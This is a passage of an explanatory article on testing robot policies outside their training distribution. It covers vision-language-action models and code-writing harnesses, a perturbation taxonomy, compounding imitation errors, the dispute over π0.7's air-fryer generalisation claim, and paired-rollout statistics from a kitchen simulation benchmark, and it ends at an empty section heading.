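# Testing robots outside their training distribution: situational awareness, task planning and physical action

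## Robots, training data and the three abilities under test

Testing a robot outside its training distribution means running it in conditions unlike those in its training data and recording how well it still works. Such tests apply only to robots that learned their behaviour from data. Rivière and Denain (2026) note in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research institute Epoch AI, that the large majority of deployed industrial robots instead follow scripted routines or a human operator's remote commands. An arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times can run on a script because the factory keeps the joint in the same place, whereas objects in a kitchen move around.

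The example from here on is a household chore in which a person tells a robot to rinse a mug and put it in the cupboard. The robot has two arms with grippers, a camera on its head and another on each wrist, and it stands at a sink that may or may not resemble the ones in its training data. The chore is only just realistic for 2026. Rivière and Denain report that the company Figure's humanoid robot could already move glasses, bowls and plates between sink, dishwasher and cabinets in February, but that Figure had not shown it doing so in a new kitchen.

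### Two ways to control the robot

A robot's policy is the learned program that turns its observations into movements. In one common arrangement, the policy is a single network called a vision-language-action model (VLA), built on a pretrained vision-language model (VLM). A VLM is a general model that takes images and text as input and produces text.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues), a paper on a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, describes the cycle by which the model controls the robot. In each cycle, the model receives the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the instruction, and outputs an action chunk, which is a short run of commands for the joints or the gripper. The robot carries out the chunk, or often only the first part of it, and the model then receives new images and computes the next chunk. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai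 AI Laboratory, predicting several commands at once limits the build-up of small errors and makes the motion smoother.

A VLM does not output movements, so builders have to add that ability. One method divides each dimension of movement, such as how far the gripper goes left or right, into 256 intervals and has the model output an interval's number as if it were a word. Another attaches a smaller network, the action expert, which starts from random numbers and refines them over a few steps into a trajectory. π0.7 pairs a VLM of 4 billion parameters with an action expert of 860 million. Builders accept this extra work because the VLM has been trained on pictures and captions from the web, which cover far more kinds of mug than any collection of robot recordings.

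A plain VLA does not write out a list of steps. If the robot pours out old coffee before it rinses the mug, that order exists only in its motions, and *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) objects that people can hardly inspect or correct such a decision. Some builders add a planner. π0.7, for instance, accepts short subtask instructions such as "open the fridge door" from a second model that looks at the scene and names the next step.

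The other arrangement leaves a general-purpose model unchanged and gives it software for operating the robot. This software, called the harness, consists of the tools, controllers, measurements and checks between the model and the robot. Early harnesses offered a fixed list of skills. In these systems, according to *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026), the language model proposed named actions, a separate model scored whether each was feasible, and the language model received text about the scene as feedback. Later harnesses let the model write code.

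Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *HexaShell*, describe a recent harness of the code-writing kind. The model writes one short piece of Python per turn, reads the printed result, and writes the next. For the mug, the turns might run as follows:

- A call named "find", with the word "mug", returns the mug's outline in a camera image.
- "Measure" combines outlines from several cameras, or an outline and a depth image, into a position, a size and an angle for the grasp, with an estimate of the error.
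- "Goto", as a dry run, reports whether the arm can reach that position, and nothing moves yet.
- The arm then moves, the gripper closes, and the printout gives the width of whatever is between the fingers.

The measuring tools exist because VLMs judge distances poorly, while a motion needs a position accurate to about a centimetre. (On the physical robots in the same work, "find" and "measure" were not yet available.)

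In this arrangement, a score depends heavily on the harness as well as the model. Using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the RoboDojo benchmark team got a success rate of 22.5% with its own agent. Gao and colleagues report 69.9% with the same model and their own agent, but they ran their own evaluation, with fewer episodes than the official protocol.

In the simulated tests of HexaShell, the clock stops while the model deliberates. This can make the system look better than it would in a real kitchen, where water from a tap keeps running while the robot decides what to do. *Towards Agentic Robots*, a survey of the field by Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists delay and expense as drawbacks of using large general models in this way.

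Many systems mix the two arrangements. *HarnessPAI* (2026) uses code to organise, call and check a learned action model, so the program sets the order of steps while the VLA provides the dexterity. In *RoboHarness*, Qu, Chen and Zhang (2026) think the general model can do without the VLA, and report that a Qwen-family model with their harness scored above leading VLAs. Their comparison covers the first ten tasks of one benchmark, which is too few to settle whether the VLA is needed.

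### Demonstrations, pretraining and fine-tuning

A VLA learns mostly from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a chore by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer records the session. According to *LA4VLA* (2026), each recording usually holds camera images, the sequence of actions and a sentence that names the goal. The collections have grown quickly. *Physical AI* reports that RT-1, a forerunner of today's VLAs, was trained on about 130,000 teleoperated episodes from 13 robots, and π0, a predecessor of π0.7, on roughly 10,000 hours of data from seven robot configurations.

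Training then adjusts the network until the recorded actions become probable, given what the robot observed at the time. Ai and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\right]$$

where D is the set of recordings, o the recent images and joint positions, C the instruction and any other context, a the chunk of actions that followed, and θ the adjustable numbers in the network. The expectation runs over D and over nothing else. If every mug in the recordings was empty, the objective puts no direct pressure on what the policy does with a full one. It may do something sensible anyway, by analogy with other recordings or thanks to the VLM underneath, but only a test can tell.

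Builders usually train a model in stages. Pretraining on broad data gives it general knowledge, and fine-tuning then adapts it to a particular robot or task with a smaller, closely matched dataset. In *DynamicVLA* (2026), for example, the VLM first trained on 150 million pairs of images and English text. The full model then trained on synthetic demonstrations of robots handling moving objects, and finally on real demonstrations from the specific robot. Fine-tuning can also use reinforcement learning, where the policy improves from the outcomes of its own attempts instead of copying a person's.

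The mixture of training data affects performance differently in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Physical Intelligence retrained π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, with parts of its data left out. Without web data, the success rate in distribution (under conditions like those in training) fell only from 83% to 82%, but the rate at which the robot followed its instruction out of distribution fell from 94% to 80%. A developer who tested only in familiar conditions could have concluded that the web data was useless. Without the recordings from stationary robots in many other homes, the out-of-distribution rate fell to 33%.

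Rivière and Denain found that builders still fine-tune pretrained models on task-specific data to get the best results on harder chores. A video of a robot rinsing a mug may therefore show a robot that has had hours of practice with that mug at that sink. In a zero-shot test, by contrast, the robot has had no training or practice on the task, or in the place, depending on which the tester has kept new.

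A general-purpose model in a harness is only partly zero-shot. It needs no robot demonstrations, but Gao and colleagues built their prompts and tools on development episodes from the same benchmarks they used for testing, though the test episodes were different. They got their best scores with about a page of written guidance per task, which another model had drafted from the records of earlier runs.

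### Rollouts, in simulation and on real robots

A rollout, or episode, is one attempt at a task from start to finish. The success rate is the share of rollouts in which the robot completes the whole task. If the task is to rinse a mug and put it away, a robot that rinses it perfectly but leaves it on the counter has failed. Gao and colleagues ran 90 episodes on physical two-armed robots, and 76 succeeded, a rate of 84%. Some benchmarks, including RoboDojo, report a score as well as a success rate, so it helps to check which number is being quoted.

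Rollouts can take place on a real robot or in a simulator, where software computes the images and the physics. In simulation, a program can put the mug back in exactly the same spot ten thousand times, move the camera by five degrees without changing anything else, and check success from the mug's true simulated position. On a real robot, a person usually has to reset the scene, and a person or an automated system has to judge the outcome from what is visible. Simulated rollouts are therefore easier to run in large numbers. A Toyota Research Institute study that Rivière and Denain cite used 1,800 real rollouts and 47,000 simulated ones.

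Simulation is weakest at modelling contact. Whether a simulated mug slips depends on the simulator's friction formula, and a real mug with wet glaze may behave differently under rubber fingertips. Simulated results are therefore good evidence about the effect of a change in camera or instruction wording, but weaker evidence about grip.

### From "can it do the task" to "what if something changes"

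Scores on the standard benchmarks are now close to the maximum. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.75% for one VLA, and 80.03% for the same model on altered versions of the tasks without further training. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) points out that LIBERO's test conditions closely resemble its training conditions, so a high score can reflect familiarity more than skill. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes pretrained VLAs that do well on the standard tasks but frequently fail when the layout, the background or an object's appearance changes. Real homes are harder still. In September 2026 Figure reported that its humanoid completed 56% of its trials at tidying, towel folding and bed making in 30 homes absent from its training data. A trial counted as completed only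 if the robot finished the whole task, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these are company figures without independent peer review. Because success on standard tasks no longer separated good systems from fragile ones, testers began to keep the task and change the conditions.

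### The mug task and the three abilities

Suppose the robot has to put the mug in the cupboard, but the mug is behind the kettle and still full of cold coffee. Noticing where the mug is and what is in it requires situational awareness. Deciding to empty it before rinsing it requires task planning. Gripping, tilting and carrying it without a slip requires physical robustness, the ability to complete movements and contacts when physical conditions vary.

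A tester can strain these abilities one at a time. In a baseline scene that the robot handles well, the mug is empty, dry and in plain view, and the rollout ends with the mug on the shelf.

If someone moves the kettle in front of the mug, the head camera shows only the kettle and a sliver of the mug's handle. A VLA may then send the arm to where mugs usually stood in its demonstrations, while in a harness the search for "mug" may return nothing. In either case, the robot fails to pick up the mug.

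In another case, the kettle is back in place and the mug is still full of coffee. This time the cameras show the coffee clearly, and the model answers "full" when asked about the mug. The robot nevertheless follows the order of steps that suits an empty mug and holds it upright under the tap. Water runs over the rim, the mug stays full, and a person stops the attempt before the mug reaches the shelf.

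In the last variant, the mug is empty again but has a slicker glaze. The robot locates it, plans the steps in the right order and closes its fingers in the right place, but the wet mug slides out into the sink. Such failures are common even in strong systems. Slipping grasps are the main remaining failure in HexaShell, and Gao and colleagues trace them to a level below the tools the model calls, where written guidance cannot help.

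The score sheet records all of these attempts as "mug not put away", but the repairs have little in common. The robot needs another camera view for the hidden mug, a different order of steps for the full one, and a better grip or a fingertip sensor for the slippery one. Qin and colleagues make the same point about a robot that fails to fetch something from a drawer. It may need better evidence about the handle, a revised order of actions or a grasp command that its arm can carry out.

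It is seldom this easy to tell which ability failed. Suppose the robot again puts a full mug under the tap, but this time nobody has asked the model about the coffee. The robot may have missed the coffee, or noticed it and planned badly, and a video of the attempt would look the same either way. If the model runs in a harness, the tester can at least read the code and the printed measurements from that turn, whereas with a plain VLA the tester has only the images and the motions.

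## What counts as a distribution shift for a robot

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which people train a system and those in which they test or use it. For an image classifier, a program that assigns a label to a picture, this is easy to state exactly. Let x be a picture and y its correct label. A shift has occurred if

$$P_{\text{test}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{train}}(x, y)$$

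A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the test distribution as a whole. If all the training photographs come from bright kitchens and all the test photographs come from dim ones, there is a shift. One new photograph of a mug is not a shift, because new draws from the same distribution nearly always differ from the old ones. A single input is out of distribution if it is very improbable under the training distribution.

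For a robot, x is the recent images, the joint positions and the instruction, and y is the movement a competent operator would make next. The inequality still defines a shift in principle, but it is harder to apply. Some changes, such as a slicker glaze on a mug, do not show in the images. The robot's own movements affect which images come next, so the test distribution depends partly on the policy under test. The training data may also be so large and mixed that nobody knows for certain what it contains.

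### Visual, semantic and behavioural changes

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, do not try to compare a test with the whole training set. They start from a base task that someone wants the robot to do, such as "put carrot on plate", and describe each test as a perturbation of that task. In their taxonomy, called ★-Gen, a task consists of a distribution of starting states, an instruction, and a rule for judging success. A perturbation turns a task τ into a new task τ<sub>P</sub>, and it can belong to one or more of three classes:

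- It is visual if the distribution of the first images changes: $p_\tau(o_0) \neq p_{\tau_P}(o_0)$.
- It is semantic if the instruction changes: $l_\tau \neq l_{\tau_P}$.
- It is behavioural if an expert policy, meaning one that completes the task, would change its distribution of actions.

The visual condition covers only the first images because later ones also depend on what the robot has done in the meantime.

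The taxonomy covers only "atomic" perturbations, loosely defined as single changes. Going from "pick up plate" to "push the cup" is not atomic because both the verb and the object change. If the robot then failed, the tester could not tell which change caused the failure. An atomic change can still belong to several classes, as some variants of the mug task show. In the base task, an empty mug stands to the left of the sink and the instruction is "rinse the mug and put it in the cupboard".

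| Change | First images | Instruction | Expert's actions | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dimmer kitchen lamp | differ | same | same | visual |
| "Wash out the mug and put it in the cupboard" | same | differs | same | semantic |
| A slicker glaze that looks the same | same | same | differ | behavioural |
| The mug to the right of the sink | differ | same | differ | visual and behavioural |
| Cold coffee in the mug | differ | same | differ | visual and behavioural |
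| A wine glass instead of the mug, named in the instruction | differ | differs | differ | all three |

The moved mug and the full mug fall into the same two classes, although the moved mug requires a different reach and the full mug requires an extra step. So we can't tell from a perturbation's class which of the robot's abilities it tests. The full mug is also a borderline case for ★-Gen, because Gao, Belkhale and colleagues exclude changes that reorder the steps of a long task.

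★-Gen divides the classes into 22 axes. For example, "viewpoint" covers camera position and partly hidden objects, and "hidden object" covers unseen changes in weight, friction or fragility. Two case studies tested 14 of the axes in more than 1,600 trials on real robots. In these trials, openly available VLAs often struggled with semantic changes, even though the underlying models had trained on huge amounts of internet text. Other benchmarks divide the changes differently. LIBERO-Plus, for example, uses seven perturbation factors.

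The formal conditions identify a change but do not measure its size. A slightly dimmer lamp and a nearly dark kitchen are both visual perturbations, so testers have to set the severity separately. The behavioural condition also depends on the choice of expert. An expert who always squeezes hard would pick up the slick mug and the ordinary one with the same motion, so the slicker glaze would not count as a perturbation.

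### Shift that the robot causes itself

A robot can leave its training distribution even in a kitchen identical to the one in its demonstrations. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left, it may tip a mug over. Skilled operators rarely knock mugs over, so the demonstrations contain few or no images of a mug rolling on its side. The policy's next movement is therefore less reliable and may push the mug further away.

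Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test inputs are independent draws from the same distribution. That assumption fails when a policy learns by copying an expert, because the policy's actions influence its later inputs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as follows:

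$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

J is the expected total cost of an attempt, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1. π is the learned policy, π* is the expert, and T is the number of steps. The error rate ε is the probability that the learned policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the *expert* visits.

The T² comes from multiplying the probability that the policy departs from the expert by the number of errors that can follow. Over T steps, that probability is at most Tε. After departing, the policy may be in states that the expert never visited, where a small ε guarantees nothing. In the worst case it errs at every remaining step, which adds at most T errors.

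Physical Intelligence's π0.7 provides a realistic number of steps. Most of the robots in its tests run at 50 commands per second and carry out 15 or 25 commands from each chunk. When they carry out 25, the policy makes a decision every half second, or 120 decisions in a one-minute mug chore. Suppose it departs from what the operator would do in one decision out of a thousand. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the expected number per chore would be 0.12. The bound on the extra cost is 120² × 0.001 = 14.4. For a two-minute chore the figures are 0.24 and 57.6, so doubling the length doubles the expected number of isolated mistakes but quadruples the bound.

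Errors do grow this badly in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite a program that predicts the next item in a sequence. During training its input is always the correct previous item, but afterward it has to work from its own previous output. With the same 120 steps and the same error rate, their formula gives about 6.7 expected mistakes, more than fifty times the figure for isolated mistakes. A robot arm will often do better, because a gripper that is slightly off course still produces images close to those in the demonstrations. The theorem also assumes a clear line between the expert's action and a different one, which continuous movement does not have. The numbers illustrate how errors can grow with the length of a task and are not predicted failure rates.

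Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation), which collects corrections in the states that the learned policy actually reaches. The policy runs, an expert supplies the right action for each state, and the developers add these pairs to the dataset and retrain, repeating the process several times. For the mug chore, a person might let the robot tip the mug over and then record how to stand it up again.

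If a policy's error rate is ε in the states that it visits *itself*, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If an operator needs three decisions to stand the mug up again, u is about 3, and the example gives 3 × 120 × 0.001 = 0.36 instead of 14.4. If the mug falls and breaks, even the operator cannot recover, so u can be as large as T and the improvement disappears. The comparison also overstates the improvement a little by using the same ε in both cases, since a policy may well make more mistakes among tipped mugs than among upright ones.

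Corrections cannot fix every kind of mistake. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that cannot match the expert everywhere, for instance because a robot's sensors differ from a person's. Such a learner cannot avoid some mistakes, and it can learn which of them compound only by interacting with the environment.

Asking an expert for corrections is also slow, so developers have looked for data that is easier to collect. *Validity Learning on Failures* (2024) fine-tuned a driving planner on its own mistakes to separate valid trajectories from invalid ones, without human labels. π0.7's training data includes failed attempts and recordings in which a person stepped in while a policy was running. When Ai and colleagues left out the episodes recorded during evaluations of earlier policies, the model did worse at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes.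 They think the wider range of situations in such data makes the model more robust. But the omitted episodes also included runs by strong specialist models, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from learning to recover.

### Testing the two kinds of shift separately

External and self-caused shifts are hard to tell apart in a kitchen robot. Dim light may cause a small error in the first grasp that tips over a mug, and the tipped mug may then cause further errors. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests the two kinds of shift separately for self-driving cars. The planners in this benchmark receive the positions of roads, cars and pedestrians directly instead of camera images, so vision errors do not affect the results.

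For the external shift, planners trained on driving data from North America and Singapore drove in 1,182 simulated scenarios in four German cities and San Francisco. The scenarios come from drone recordings and contain many more pedestrians and cyclists than the planners' usual test set. The benchmark's term for the external shift is "semantic shift", but this differs from ★-Gen's use of the term because no instruction changes.

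For the drift test, the simulator adds random errors to the planner's acceleration and steering commands. In one version, each error is independent of the last, like the jitter of a worn motor. In the other, errors persist for around half a second, like a gust of crosswind. The scores below are out of 100 and come from tests with persistent errors at their highest level.

| Planner | How it was built | Usual test set | New cities | Usual set with drift | New cities with drift |
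|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | hand-written rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 70.5 | 40.9 |
| PlanTF | imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 42.7 | 23.1 |
| PLUTO | imitation plus rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 63.4 | 29.8 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 52.9 | 30.0 |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 87.1 | 68.6 |

Four of the five planners score within about four points of each other on the usual test set, and those scores give no reason to expect the gaps in the other columns. PDM-Closed lost most of its points in the new cities by driving slowly. It covered only about half the distance the human drivers did, but it had as few collisions as any planner in the table. Under drift, Diffusion Planner failed as the theory of compounding errors would suggest. In one example, it slid away from the centre of its lane over several seconds and then crossed into oncoming traffic.

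Persistent errors did more harm than jitter. At the highest level, Diffusion Planner scored 63.4 with jitter and 52.9 with persistent errors, even though the benchmark's settings make the persistent errors about half as large on average. Jitter partly cancels out because its errors are independent, while persistent errors keep pushing the car the same way.

CaRL held up best in both tests. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that random exploration during training forced it to visit off-course states and recover from them, which would give it a similar benefit to correction data. They also note that CaRL trained on a reward close to the benchmark's scoring rules, and they leave open how much each factor contributed. The comparison included only one planner trained with reinforcement learning, so the results do not establish that reinforcement learning in general protects against shift.

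In the last column, most planners' scores fell much less under the two shifts together than the sum of their separate drops. Diffusion Planner lost 52 points in the new cities and 37 under drift, but 60 under both. This is probably due to the scoring rather than resilience. A serious violation sets a scenario's score to zero, so a scenario that already scores zero in calm conditions cannot fall any further.

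The drift test also only approximates self-caused shift. The simulator pushes the car off course, so the test measures how well a planner recovers, not how often it would drift off course by itself. The new-city scores depend on the benchmark's design. Its designers relaxed several thresholds there because even the recorded human drivers scored only about 65 under the normal ones. The scores also depend on how other traffic is simulated. In the table, other road users replay their recorded movements, but when simulated vehicles reacted to the planner's car, PLUTO's score in the new cities rose from 36.7 to 63.0.

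### Unseen relative to what?

The driving planners were trained on a single public dataset, so anyone can check that Munich is not in it. This check is rarely possible for robot policies. π0.7, for example, was trained on recordings from many robots, homes and laboratories, as well as public robot datasets, videos of people and web material. Outsiders cannot search the training set of a commercial model such as GPT-6 Astra.

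A tester who calls a task "unseen" therefore has to say what it is being compared with. ★-Gen compares it with the base task, while another benchmark, INT-ACT, compares it with the fine-tuning data. The strictest standard compares it with everything the model ever trained on. A mug that is missing from the robot recordings may still appear in the web images used to pretrain the VLM, so it can count as unseen by a looser standard but not by the strictest one.

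Some developers copy a scene from a large training set and change it. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues warn that scenes from someone else's data are hard to reproduce, so the copy may differ from the original in unintended ways. Other developers have tested robots in environments that closely match training. When Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5, it wrote that developers were evaluating its earlier model π0 and other recent VLAs this way.

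With π0.7, the company made a much bolder claim, namely that the model can combine skills from its training data to do new tasks. Its best-known example is a robot that loads a sweet potato into an air fryer. The argument from such a success to generalisation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The robot completed the task.
2. Its training data contained no episodes of that task.
3. A policy that completes a task absent from its training data must have adapted or combined what it learned from other tasks.
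4. Therefore, the policy generalises to new tasks.

The robot's success at the task depended on how much help it received. In their announcement of the model, Ai and colleagues report that, given only the instruction "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", the robot did part of the task after a few false starts but did not finish. It did much better when a person talked it through steps such as "open the air fryer". The developers then used these coaching sessions to train a second policy to issue the steps, which required no new recordings of arm movements. With this policy giving the instructions, the robot did about as well as with a live coach. But the order of the steps came from a person, so the result is evidence that π0.7 can carry out unfamiliar steps and provides little evidence about whether it can plan an unfamiliar task.

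According to Ai and colleagues, their robot data contained no episodes "for this task", although similar appliances appeared in other contexts in videos of people and in external datasets. After a long search, they found two episodes in which a robot closes an air fryer in a home, as well as recordings of a Franka robot arm in DROID, a public dataset. (BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* instead reports two relevant episodes in total.) The claim that the task was absent from the training data seems true if "the task" means putting a sweet potato into an air fryer with this particular robot, but false if it means putting an object into an air fryer.

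The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* raises this objection. In the DROID video, the Franka arm opens an air fryer's drawer and places a bottle inside, which is very similar in structure to loading a sweet potato. A policy might manage the new task by recalling a near match and adjusting it slightly, in which case the third premise would establish very little. The Decoder compares this with data contamination in language models, where test questions also appeared in the training text.

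One of the company's two answers is that the episodes look "quite different" from what its robot did in the experiment. This is partly convincing, because the robot in the experiment was mobile and had a different body, so it could not simply have replayed the Franka arm's joint movements. Some transfer between robots must have occurred, even if the idea of opening the drawer and putting something in it came from the recording.

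In the other answer, Ai and colleagues concede that with so much data it is hard to determine which tasks are truly unseen, and that the model may mainly be "remixing" behaviours from other situations. They argue that remixing is the essence of compositional generalisation, and that users benefit either way because they can instruct the robot instead of collecting new data. That is a fair answer for a user who wants help with an air fryer. But whether the robot recalled a near match or combined distant skills greatly affects how well we should expect it to cope with an appliance that isn't similar to any in the data.

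Other results in the paper are relevant to the dispute but do not settle it. Success rates were often above 90% on seen tasks and between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. What the company labels "unseen" therefore does seem to be harder for the model, though the unseen tasks may also have been harder in themselves. In another experiment, the developers trained one model without the fifth of the robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random fifth. The first model did much worse on short unseen tasks. Variety in the training data clearly helps with new tasks, but this does not show which recordings led to any particular success.

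A more direct test would be to remove the two closing episodes and the DROID air-fryer recordings from the training data, retrain the model, and coach it through the sweet potato task again. If it did as well as before, those recordings could not explain its success. If it failed, The Decoder's interpretation would look much stronger.

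## How the effect of a shift is measured

Suppose a robot puts the mug away in 15 of 20 attempts under the usual kitchen lamp and in 12 of 20 under a dimmer one. The success drop is the success rate in unchanged conditions minus the rate under the shift, which here is 15 percentage points. The dimmer lamp may have caused the drop, but the mug may also have stood in more awkward places during those attempts, or the three extra failures may have been due to chance.

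*RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that compares each attempt under a shift with an attempt in the same scene without the shift. The benchmark runs in RoboCasa365, a simulator of household kitchens. The results come from 1,040 rollouts of a version of GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA), that was trained on the same family of chores.

### Choosing tasks the policy can already do

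A shift can't lower a policy's success rate much if the policy already fails nearly every time. If a robot puts a mug away in one attempt out of ten, its success rate can drop by at most 10 percentage points. Wang and colleagues therefore first screened 16 chores in unchanged ("clean") conditions. They ran ten rollouts of each chore and discarded the six chores with three successes or fewer. They then ran ten more rollouts of each remaining chore and kept those with at least 12 successes across all 20. Four chores passed: stacking bowls in a cabinet (16 successes), putting a pan in the sink to soak (15), rinsing the sink (14) and washing lettuce (14). They fixed the candidate chores and thresholds before anyone saw a perturbed rollout, so nobody could select chores because they showed large drops.

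Filtering tasks by their success rate over 20 rollouts is imprecise. GR00T succeeded at rinsing the sink in all of its first ten attempts but in only four of the next ten. The filter excluded steaming food in the microwave, which had 11 successes, although its true success rate may well be higher than that of rinsing the sink. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 34% to 74% for the microwave task and from 48% to 86% for the sink task.

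Selection can also inflate the baseline, because the robot completes some chores partly by luck. The clean successes in the main experiment total 59 of 80, the same as in the screening. If the same episodes were used for both, even a change that only affected which chores succeeded by luck would tend to show a small drop. The drops under dimmer light were close to zero, so the inflation was probably slight.

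### Fixing the severity in advance

The benchmark perturbs four factors, each at three severity levels: lighting, the external camera's angle, the starting position of the robot's base, and image blur. To set the levels, Wang and colleagues reset and rendered 156 scenes and checked that the images and starting positions were valid. They ran no policy at this stage, so they could not have tuned the levels to make the robot fail.

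For the camera and the base, each scene has one random direction of change, and the level sets only the size of the change. For example, a camera that turns slightly left at level 1 turns further left at level 3. The levels rank severity only within a single factor, so a six-degree camera turn and a 40% cut in the light are not necessarily equally severe, although both are level 2.

### Paired rollouts and the success drop

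Each of the four chores has 20 starting scenes. The robot attempted every scene once in clean conditions and once under each of the twelve shifts, which makes 4 × 20 × 13 = 1,040 rollouts. Two rollouts form a pair if they have the same object positions, instruction, time limit and random numbers for the policy, and differ only in the perturbation. The random numbers matter because GR00T, like π0.7, starts from noise when it computes its movements. Wang and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same scene produced different movements unless the runs shared a random seed.

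A pair can have four outcomes. Let N<sub>SF</sub> be the number of pairs in which the clean rollout succeeds and the perturbed one fails, N<sub>FS</sub> the number with the reverse, and N<sub>SS</sub> the number in which both succeed. The clean rollouts then have N<sub>SS</sub> + N<sub>SF</sub> successes, and the perturbed ones have N<sub>SS</sub> + N<sub>FS</sub>. The shared successes cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

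$$\Delta SR = \frac{N_{SF} - N_{FS}}{N}$$

where N is the number of pairs, 80 for each condition. The clean success rate is 59 of 80, or 0.738, in every row below.

| Shift | Level | Success to failure | Failure to success | Success rate under the shift | Success drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light at 80% | 1 | 7 | 6 | 0.725 | 0.012 |
| Light at 60% | 2 | 5 | 7 | 0.762 | −0.025 |
| Light at 40% | 3 | 10 | 8 | 0.713 | 0.025 |
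| Camera turned up to 2° | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.738 | 0.000 |
| Camera turned up to 6° | 2 | 21 | 6 | 0.550 | 0.188 |
| Camera turned up to 10° | 3 | 18 | 7 | 0.600 | 0.138 |
| Base moved, typically 2 cm and 2° | 1 | 14 | 8 | 0.663 | 0.075 |
| Base moved, typically 5 cm and 5° | 2 | 19 | 7 | 0.588 | 0.150 |
| Base moved, typically 10 cm and 10° | 3 | 24 | 3 | 0.475 | 0.263 |
| Slight blur | 1 | 22 | 7 | 0.550 | 0.188 |
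| Medium blur | 2 | 44 | 3 | 0.225 | 0.513 |
| Strong blur | 3 | 59 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.738 |

At camera level 1, four successes became failures and four failures became successes, so the drop in success rate is (4 − 4)/80 = 0 even though eight outcomes changed. At camera level 2, the drop is (21 − 6)/80 = 0.188. Strong blur turned all 59 successes into failures and no failures into successes, so the drop equals the whole clean success rate.

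A small disturbance can turn a failure into a success by chance. A gripper that would have just missed a bowl may move a few millimetres differently and catch it. These differences can grow over a long chore, so some outcomes would probably flip under almost any disturbance. The pairs that went from failure to success therefore do not mean that a crooked camera helps. The eight changed pairs at camera level 1 show that turning the camera two degrees can alter the result, but not whether the policy is sensitive to camera angle in particular. Rerunning the clean scenes with a second random seed would show how many outcomes flip without any change to the camera.

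### Testing whether a drop could be chance

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the pairs that changed. If the camera turn had no systematic effect, each changed pair would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. At camera level 2, 27 pairs changed and only six of them went from failure to success. The probability that 27 fair tosses come out at least this lopsided, in either direction, is

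$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{27}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{27} \approx 0.006$$

Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference. An exact test that ignores the pairing and compares 59 of 80 with 44 of 80 gives a p-value of about 0.02. This test is weaker because it treats the differences between easy and hard scenes as noise.

Wang and colleagues tested twelve conditions, so one of them may look significant by chance. The strictest common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by twelve, which gives about 0.004. Camera level 2 and slight blur (p = 0.008) narrowly miss this threshold. The largest base shift and the two stronger blurs meet it easily.

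Wang and colleagues report bootstrap intervals. A program draws at random from the recorded pairs, allowing repeats, and recomputes the drop. It does this 10,000 times. For camera level 2, the middle 95% of the results run from 6 to 31 points, so the robot almost certainly does worse with the camera turned, but how much worse is uncertain.

### Where in the task the failures come

A robot that never touches the mug and one that drops it in front of the cupboard both count as failures. To separate such cases, Wang and colleagues divide each chore into two or three milestones. For rinsing the sink, the milestones are running the water, wetting two of the basin's three zones, and wetting all three. A program called StageTracker checks the simulator's true state at every step and marks the milestones as reached, in order. It never removes a mark, so the record shows the furthest point the robot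 reached, even if the robot later undid its work. As a check, its developers replayed 20 successful demonstrations, and all of them passed the milestones in the expected order.

The analysis covers only pairs in which the clean rollout succeeded and the perturbed one failed. Turning the camera (level 2) and adding slight blur cause the same drop of 0.188, but four of the 21 failures (19.0%) with the turned camera came before the first milestone, compared with eight of 22 (36.4%) with slight blur. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that equal drops can come from different kinds of failure. That is plausible, but with so few failures, chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

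The pattern is much clearer within blur. As the blur gets stronger, the share of failures that occur before the first milestone rises from 8 of 22 to 26 of 44 and then to all 59. Under strong blur, the robot that had been rinsing the sink no longer turns on the water.

The first missing milestone shows where the task failed but not why. If the robot grips the mug loosely at the counter and it slips out at the cupboard, the tracker records a failure at the last stage, although the mistake came near the start. The tracker can also miss a failure. Under some base shifts, the robot reached every milestone for soaking the pan but did not meet the simulator's official success criterion.

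### When a stronger shift does less harm

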